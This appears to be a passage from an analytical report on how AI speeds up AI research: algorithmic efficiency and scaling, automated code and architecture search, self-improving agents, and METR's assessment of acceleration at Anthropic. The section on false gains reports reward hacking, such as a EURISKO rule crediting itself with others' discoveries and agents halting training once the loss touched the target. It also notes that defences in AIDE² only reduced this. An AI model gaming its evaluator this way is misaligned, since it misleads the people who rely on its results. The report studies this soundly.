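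They began by removing later improvements from small transformers one at a time, such as better optimisers and better ways to represent word order. Most of these improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements and the switch from LSTMs to transformers made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would predict 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenisation and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023.

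Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which explained most of the missing progress. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Replacing an earlier scaling law that favoured larger models with the Chinchilla rule, which scales models and data equally, added another 3.7-fold gain. All other improvements contributed only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

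The gap widens because the two scaling laws have different exponents. If reducible error falls with compute T as T^(−a) for an old design and as T^(−b) for a new one, with b larger than a, the compute saving grows as T^(1−a/b). For example, if a is 0.08 and b is 0.1, the saving grows as T^0.2, so a 100,000-fold increase in compute makes it ten times as large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in small runs of about 10^16 operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law.

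These totals are extrapolated a long way from scaling experiments whose largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so small errors in the exponents change them a great deal. Tadepalli cites a total of 6,930-fold, twice the current figure, apparently from an earlier version of the same work. The study covers innovations only up to 2023 and includes no experiments on data selection or reinforcement learning.

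Ho and colleagues had also considered letting the exponents change, but concluded that the effect was negligible because it barely improved their fit. However, newer models in the historical record are usually also larger, so it is hard to tell from that record whether time or scale made the algorithms look better. The controlled comparison is better evidence, and it strongly suggests that some major advances depend on scale, even if the 352-fold figure is far off.

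Measured progress can also depend on the old algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers, all built to the same modern design. Their algorithmic advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against a plain transformer. Because the design never changes, the apparent progress over the LSTM comes from using an existing invention at larger scales.

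### Would better algorithms stall without more compute?

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, or the smaller of A (algorithms) and T (compute), multiplied by T. Better algorithms therefore raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them.

| Algorithms A | Training compute T | Capability |
|---|---|---|
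| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 |

Doubling A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows. Doubling compute then quadruples capability, because the laboratory can use more of its existing algorithms. Under these conditions, automated researchers could find better algorithms without making models more capable.

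This would be hard to notice while compute was growing. If algorithms stayed ahead of compute, capability would equal T². An analyst who assumed capability was A × T would divide by T and infer that A had grown as fast as compute. Half of the progress would seem to come from algorithms, but all progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the counterargument that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. They had little reason to look for methods that would get the most from a fixed amount of compute, and could not have tested methods that needed far more than they had. If chips became scarce for a long time, or if AI researchers had to improve models on fixed hardware, research could shift towards methods for smaller runs. Some academic laboratories already work this way.

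I would not expect the historical record to settle this, because the largest developers have never faced a long freeze in compute.

 

Reasoning models partly support the reply. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But these models use much more compute for inference, so the new method shifted some of the demand for chips from pretraining to inference.

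If algorithms add less to capability when compute is fixed, the threshold is higher than 15%. If they added half as much, for example, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 31%.

### Final training runs and experiments

Final training runs use only a small part of developers' research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that they took 10% of OpenAI's in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu for Chinese companies, and by Morrison and colleagues for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

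A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could therefore keep enlarging its final training runs for a while. Raising their share of its compute from 10% to 20% would double training compute and add about 4.5 ECI points. Using every chip for the final run would add only about 15 points, roughly one year of progress at the recent pace, and would leave none for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

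Scale-dependent algorithms make those experiments more expensive, because a method that would greatly improve a large model may show little benefit in a small test, or even make the small model worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute could therefore prevent laboratories from discovering such methods as well as from using them.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues model what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress follows the Jones equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

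growth of time horizon = (response of horizon to training compute) × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

They put the response at about 0.45. Slower growth in compute means smaller increases in training runs and fewer new algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

To check that the response of time horizon to compute is roughly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, a single slope fitted both families well, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers do not consider this decisive.

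Their forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A model with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows. If the levelling off among large models is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

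The forecast can't be used to judge whether the research loop could make up for slower compute growth, because in the main version of its model, neither human nor AI labour speeds up the discovery of algorithms. Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers whose abilities improved with each new AI model could change it much more.

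In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) expected a milder slowdown, partly offset by more investment in algorithms. They also thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once time horizons reached tens of hours. Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, may already be close to that point.

The proportional rule also fits recent progress less well than progress before 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold, though compute costs were growing no faster. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, which at first used so little of the training budget that developers could expand it very quickly. If so, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, and the post predicted that slowdown for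 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no clear slowdown by September 2026. New methods can evidently speed up progress for two years or more without faster growth in compute, but it is not yet known how long they could do so if compute stopped growing.

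## Automated search for architectures, training methods and faster code

Researchers improve AI algorithms mostly by changing something, running an experiment and keeping the change if it helps. Programs have done parts of this work for decades, and language models have greatly widened the range of changes a program can try. How much automated search contributes to AI research depends on what it can change and how much computing it takes to distinguish real improvements from false ones.

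### The search loop

An automated search needs a working program to start from and an evaluator, usually more code, that scores each new version. One round goes as follows:

1. The system picks one or more earlier versions from an archive.
2. It proposes a change and writes the code.
3. It runs the new version, and the evaluator scores the result.
4. It stores the new version in the archive or discards it, and the next round starts from the updated archive.

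AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, uses two language models to propose changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the fast Gemini Flash supplies a broad range of ideas and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies deeper ones. People still have to set up the search by providing instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Only top-ranked programs that also give correct results enter the archive.

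A system that always builds on its highest-scoring program can get stuck on one that no small change improves, even if a very different program would be better. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a varied archive of programs, for example by evolving several separate populations.

### What language models changed

From about 2017 to 2020, the main form of automated design was *neural architecture search*. A person listed the possible layers and ways to connect them, and an algorithm looked for the best combination. With 20 layers and five options for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, but all of them use parts that people had already thought of. Such a search could not have invented the transformer unless someone had put its attention mechanism on the list. It also took a lot of computation, because the most reliable way to score a candidate was to train it from scratch.

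A language model can propose any operation it can write as code. It can also read research papers, error messages and notes on why earlier attempts failed, whereas older search algorithms learned from little more than the candidates' scores. Training each candidate still takes as much compute as before, so a better proposer can only reduce how many candidates a laboratory has to train.

### Searching for architectures

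ASI-Arch, a system from a group of Chinese universities and institutes, was an early attempt at architecture search that wasn't limited to a fixed list of parts. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a fixed-size memory, which reduces the computation for long texts but can't keep all the earlier information. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers.

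In ASI-Arch, one agent proposed each design and wrote its code, using earlier results and about 150 notes from the research literature. Other agents trained and tested the design and recorded the findings. The score gave equal weight to prediction loss, benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. These took about 10,000 GPU hours (GPUs are the usual chips for training), or nearly six per experiment.

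In these small tests, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and called 105 "state-of-the-art". They then trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters. The top design averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

The gain therefore held at larger scale, but it was small. It was nearly three times Mamba2's gain over DeltaNet, as claimed, but this put the new design only 0.6 points ahead of Mamba2. Scores on single tests vary far more than that. On one reading test, a human refinement of DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below the original. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by less than 0.1 points and did worse than Mamba2. The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on six tests it had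 not used.

The number of discoveries is also less impressive than it sounds. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a broader system for architectures, data and training algorithms, reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, but says only that the architectures surpassed DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues argue that discoveries grow steadily with compute. A count of designs that beat a fixed baseline can rise steadily even if the best design stops improving, although they also found that losses kept falling late in the search. They first published the work as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, but these results don't support the comparison to AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go.

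*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) reported a stronger result, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run 16 research agents. Each agent had a profile from a different field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes but also shared results. The search was limited to 80 rounds, 63 of which produced a trained and tested model. Each model had about 150 million parameters, and each trial used about a hundred times as much compute as one of ASI-Arch's small experiments.

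With so few trials, the choice of which agent gets the next one matters. Liu and colleagues picked the agent with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln(total trials) / trials by this agent)

where c is a constant and recent trials count for more. The reward is the amount by which a new design beats the best earlier one. The second term favours agents that have had few turns. After 50 trials, for example, it is 1.4c for an agent with two trials and 0.63c for an agent with ten.

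The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026 that stores what it has read in a matrix. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that contributes the same background information to every query. The model updates this memory first, then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error. Four agents developed the idea in turn. One updated the memories in the opposite order, which made retrieval worse, and another used that failure to find the better order.

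Liu and colleagues then trained both designs with equal compute at 1.3 billion parameters. The new design did better in every category, though by different margins than at the smaller size.

| Test | Baseline to new design, 150 million parameters | Baseline to new design, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better) | 34.9 to 33.8 | 16.1 to 15.7 |
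| Common-sense reasoning, accuracy | 43.6% to 43.3% | 52.7% to 54.5% |
| Finding facts in a synthetic text, accuracy | 25.8% to 29.8% | 66.9% to 67.3% |

This is good evidence that a search on small models can find a design that also helps a model nine times as large. That larger model is still much smaller than leading models, and Liu and colleagues do not report any use of the design in a production model.

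They also tested how the way the agents were organised affected the search. The best score was 1.04 with the full system, but 0.54 without the disciplinary profiles, 0.56 without private notes and 0.76 when agents took turns in a fixed order. They report one search for each arrangement, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Searching for training methods

A better training algorithm, such as a new objective or a new rule for updating parameters, can make every later training run more efficient. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can design one. Its ten research projects cover a range of methods, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and two that modify existing models without training.

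In each task, an agent has four hours and one GPU to rewrite the project's code. It can try its ideas on a quick, approximate test. The organisers then run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent cannot access scores the result. A score of 0.1 means the code performs as well as the original algorithm, and a score of 1 is the theoretical optimum.

Six systems made 290 attempts in all and averaged 0.166. The best system, built on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which means it covered about a sixth of the distance from the original algorithm to the optimum. In 124 attempts, the agent made the project worse.

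Most of the agents' submissions did not change how the model learned. Of the 263 that altered anything, 141 adjusted only things like training length, model capacity or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the learning procedure and averaged 0.226. When agents put more effort into reasoning, the share that changed the procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. More reasoning may also have improved the scores in other ways, so the gap between the two groups does not prove that changing the procedure caused the better results.

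The scoring scale makes the agents look weaker than they may be. For some tasks, the optimum is perfect prediction, which no algorithm can reach because text is partly unpredictable. Chi and colleagues also provide no human results for comparison. The low scores show room for improvement in theory, but not how much a good researcher would have improved the results in four hours.

Their finding about shallow changes fits other evidence. Karpathy's *autoresearch* project lets an agent freely edit a small training script. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the agent's edits amounted to a search over hyperparameters, and older optimisation programs built for such searches did better.

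### Searching for faster code

Automated search has had its clearest practical success in making code faster without changing its results. AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster (a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices). This reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up around 5% of it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% improvement is worth roughly three days of normal progress.

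AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve had cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing fast-access memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, though Klarna's code presumably had much more room for improvement than Google's. Neither announcement gives the cost of the searches or the number that failed, so these successes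 can't be used to calculate a return on compute.

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it does not translate into an equal speedup of real training. Comparing models on the same code is more informative than the size of any one speedup.

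Gains are much smaller on code that experts have already optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, participants have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two. In July 2026, METR (2026) published a study of how much further agents could cut the time. Each agent started from the code that set the 78th record, about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

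METR compares agents with human researchers using the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

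GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

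The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement took $10,000 of human work, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 would be $14,400, but at $1,000 it would be $120. The comparison also somewhat favors humans, because only the agents' costs include GPU time. METR thinks its agents used their GPUs inefficiently but does not expect a better setup to raise the maximum speedup by much.

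The difference between 52-fold and 1.5% comes mainly from the starting code. Anthropic's test starts with code that leaves a lot for a model to fix, while contest participants had already removed most of the easy inefficiencies. A leading laboratory's code is probably closer to the contest's, at least in the parts that use the most compute.

Small gains can still accumulate. In an April analysis of the contest's first 77 records, METR (2026) found that ideas it classed as shallow or moderate accounted for about 21-fold of a 31-fold speedup. Four of the 77 records credited AI agents alongside people, and none of those four contained a deep idea. The Muon optimiser, a human invention from the contest's third record, later helped to train the much larger Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

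### Searching for better research agents

A search can also improve the agent that does the research. The startup Weco built AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on tasks such as machine learning engineering and kernel optimisation. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes its results in the article *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*.

AIDE² completed 100 rounds in eight days without human help. It rejected about 90% of the proposals and kept seven successively better versions of the inner agent. On three benchmarks the search had not used, it outperformed a version engineers had hand-tuned for two years. These figures come from Weco's report, and independent researchers have not yet adequately replicated them.

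### Why faster code comes before better architectures

Among these searches, only AlphaEvolve's clearly changed how a company trains its leading models.

| Search | What it changed | Larger scale | Use in a production model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A kernel | Gain measured in Gemini's own training | Yes |
| ASI-Arch | Architecture | Small gain held at 1.3 billion parameters | None reported |
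| Liu and colleagues | Architecture | Gain held at 1.3 billion parameters, by uneven margins | None reported |
| AI4AI-Bench | Training algorithms | Not tested | None reported |
| Anthropic's test | Training code for a small model | Not tested | None reported |
| METR's NanoGPT runs | Training code for a small model | Not tested | None reported |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Gain carried over to three new benchmarks | None reported |

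Differences in how long verification takes explain much of this pattern. To check a kernel, a system runs it on sample inputs, compares the output with that of the old kernel and measures its speed. This takes seconds and can run on the same type of chip the company uses for training. If a check takes ten seconds, a laboratory can test about 2,000 versions of a kernel in the time ASI-Arch needed to train one tiny model on one GPU.

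An architecture can't be tested as directly, because the system has to train a model with it. A small model provides only indirect evidence about a large one, since some algorithms show their full advantage only at scale. METR notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows how valuable a new pretraining method is for a leading model.

Random variation between training runs increases the computation needed to test a change. Suppose training time varies by about 1% from run to run, and a change saves 0.5%. To make the gain twice as large as the uncertainty in the comparison, a researcher needs about 32 runs of each version. In the NanoGPT contest, that takes around an hour and a half on eight GPUs, but it is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, even though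 a single training run took less than two minutes.

Some research on how models learn also takes little compute to check. METR expects this for parts of post-training and inference, and laboratories have small-scale tests for pretraining. But agents that propose more ideas will not proportionally speed up the discovery of large-model architectures unless the small-scale tests become more reliable or experimental compute grows. Faster kernels let the same chips run slightly more experiments, but the chip's maximum speed limits how much faster kernels can get.

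### How searches produce false gains

A search that tries many changes will find some that only look good. If 100 versions of a program are equally fast, and each measurement is off by about 1%, the luckiest version will appear about 2.5% faster. The apparent gain disappears when someone measures it again. METR reran every claimed improvement in the NanoGPT study more than 40 times and found that this had happened to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

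A system can also raise its evaluation score without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An early case occurred in EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and improve its own rules. One rule gained a nearly perfect rating by adding its name to the discoveries of other rules, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a history of self-improving systems. In METR's study, agents stopped training as soon as the loss touched the target. This counted as a faster run, but the method was too fragile to be useful elsewhere.

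A real gain on the score can also fail to carry over to other abilities. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prediction error as the only goal, the resulting design was much better at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at common-sense reasoning and retrieval than the design from the main search. Even in the main search, the winning design beat the baseline by 50% to 29% on the low-compute retrieval test, but by only four percentage points on the full test.

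The best defence against reward hacking is to prevent the agent from accessing the score that decides the result. AI4AI-Bench does this with its separate evaluator. In AIDE², the outer agent could not see the private scores that decided which versions survived, and each evaluation had a fixed compute budget so that a version could not win by using more compute. These measures reduced reward hacking in AIDE² but did not eliminate it.

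Even a reliable evaluator can stop providing useful feedback. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that a self-improving agent stalls once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. Cambridge researchers and their partners at NVIDIA and Flower Labs have proposed a method for overcoming this limit. Until such methods work broadly, people have to keep supplying harder tests.

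### Is the new version better at making the next one?

Most of these searches improve a product but not the system doing the searching, so the gains do not compound. Researchers can test whether a new version of the search system is also better at making the next improvement by giving the old and new versions the same starting program, budget and hidden evaluator, then comparing what each produces.

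Improvements may compound in agents that edit their own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents an agent that both does coding tasks and rewrites itself, so better coding could lead to better rewriting, "hopefully compounding". Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps a growing archive of self-modifying agents, including some low-scoring ones because their descendants may turn out to be the best.

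The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, from 20% to 50%. In a control experiment that kept the agent proposing the changes fixed, the score reached only 39%. This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent better at making improvements can produce better results. But the evidence covers only one kind of task, and the language model inside the agent never changed. The final 11-point advantage does not show that each generation was better at making improvements than the last.

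GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's internal "RSI Index", up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Huxiu points out that the index measures the ability to contribute to AI research. Scores on research tasks do not show whether improved systems are better at making further improvements, and Huxiu finds insufficient public evidence that they are.

Weco ran a more direct test. It defines four levels of self-improvement:

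| Level | What the system achieves |
|---|---|
| 0 | It can run the loop, but people make improvements faster |
| 1 | It improves itself more cost-effectively than people can improve it |
| 2 | The improved agent is also a better improver |
| 3 | Progress keeps accelerating on the same budget |

Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE². To test for Level 2, it used an improved version as the outer agent. The search reached its best result sooner, but that result was no better than before. An improver like this would shorten each search without giving the next one a better starting point.

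## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Automated search covers only part of a laboratory's work. Researchers also choose problems, interpret results, wait for training runs to finish and decide what goes into the next model. The overall speedup depends on how much of this work AI speeds up and on whether the laboratory can use the time saved.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 hours for the part without AI and six for the part with it, so the whole goes about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, a speedup of only 2.5. In general, if AI makes a share s of the working time k times faster,

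speedup = 1/(1 − s + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup if that part goes ten times faster | Speedup if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

Raising the automated share of research work from 60% to 90% speeds up research far more than raising it from zero to 60%, so a laboratory could use AI heavily for years with modest results and then speed up quickly.

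The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they do more of a task when it takes less time. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Some of that extra work was surely useful, but people had presumably skipped it before because it was worth less than their other work, so counting it all as time saved overstates the uplift.

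Making researchers faster doesn't speed up a laboratory by the same factor, because the supply of chips still limits experiments. There is plenty of evidence about how much AI speeds up individual tasks and people, though it is hard to interpret. Evidence about the pace of a whole laboratory is rare, and most of what is public comes from Anthropic.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This shows that engineers' work has changed, but it is weak evidence that they work faster, because instructing an agent and checking its code can take as long as typing the code.

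The amount of code engineers produce is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output (Kwa 2026). He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, and he gets this result in all of the several standard economic models he uses for how coding combines with other work. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

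In a simple model where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would want eight times as much code only if they also had eight times as much of everything else, so total output would have risen eightfold. If the two can partly replace each other, and the elasticity of output with respect to code is one half, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. If agents also need twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. If the elasticity is also one third instead of one half, output rises 1.6-fold. Kwa's result is therefore plausible, but it relies on an assumption about code quality that counting lines can't test.

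### What people report and what a trial measured

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are the obvious alternative, but they can be badly wrong. METR (2025) gave experienced software developers real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, an uplift of about 0.84.

The trial tested early-2025 tools in one setting, so its result is weak evidence about current agents. METR (2026) has since collected newer data on how AI speeds up developers. The trial's finding that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed still applies. METR also ran an agent by itself on a few of the trial's tasks and found that its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. A developer who saw the tests pass could easily have underestimated how much work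 remained.

Self-reports from Anthropic have nevertheless climbed steeply. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that workers in the August 2025 survey could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks. In one Anthropic survey, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong. The gap between median and mean suggests that a few people gave very high answers. In April 2026, staff reported an uplift of about 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express) reports that by October, people using the most capable internal model reported about 12x, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

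METR considers the twelvefold figure very weak evidence. It comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little effort. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a more formal survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A rise from four to twelve in staff's estimates would mean that real uplift had tripled only if staff overestimated by the same factor each time. That factor may have changed, because the surveys asked different groups about different models, and people may exaggerate more when a new model impresses them.

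Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If that speedup applied to only 55% of the work, research would go about twice as fast.

### How much research AI leads, and how much compute it uses

Anthropic has tried to record who does its AI research and development rather than rely on impressions. Its R&D Automation Index, which the company described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimates the share of this work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

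This index is better evidence than code share because it covers research tasks and measures how much responsibility the model had. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how generously they rate would look like a change in the work. The index also doesn't measure time. If the work that Claude leads had taken people a quarter of their time and now took none, research would go 1.33 times as fast. Supervision still takes time, which lowers that figure, while Claude's help with the other 74% raises it.

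OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, equivalent to doubling about every four weeks. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and growth at that rate has to end soon. The increase shows that OpenAI found agents worth a rapidly growing part of a scarce resource. This is more persuasive evidence of their value than an opinion poll because the chips had other uses, but it doesn't measure how much research the agents produced.

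### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research across a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, survey results by team, and data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

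According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two.

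Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and they disagreed among themselves. They had initially doubted that progress could double, because research has diminishing returns and has depended on growing compute. The evidence deserves some extra weight because it persuaded them despite these doubts, although outsiders can't see most of it.

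#### Why training compute does not explain it

Larger training runs are the most obvious alternative explanation. METR had figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work and is confident that faster growth in that compute did not cause the acceleration.

The size of the acceleration makes this easier to believe. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15 points a year and has since risen by about 29. If the index responds to training compute as the public ECI does, rising about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, the extra 14 points a year would require compute's annual growth factor to be more than eight times larger. A company that had been scaling compute fivefold a year would have had to switch to more than fortyfold, which Anthropic's staff would almost certainly have noticed.

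If compute kept contributing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than 1.9-fold. For example, if compute and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier 15 points, compute would still supply 7.5 points and algorithms would now supply 21.5, nearly three times as much as before.

That is a large increase to attribute to AI assistance, since even a true twelvefold uplift would raise research effort only 2.3-fold if labour had an elasticity of a third. AI might still account for it if better models also make each experiment more useful, or if labour matters more than its share of spending suggests. But part of the acceleration may have come from something other than AI, or the index may overstate it.

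#### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this guess substantially uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. On a simple reading, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI added about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would have reached about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. The baseline period already included some help from AI, so the 1.6 covers only AI's additional effect, and its total effect may be larger.

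Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of research, but they would also fit many other values, since METR found them hard to interpret.

#### What the redactions leave

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material. METR warns that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

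Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

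His reason is plausible, but most of the evidence for attributing the index's growth to AI is not public. Readers can examine the growth itself, so the 1.9 is a much firmer number than the 80%.

### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

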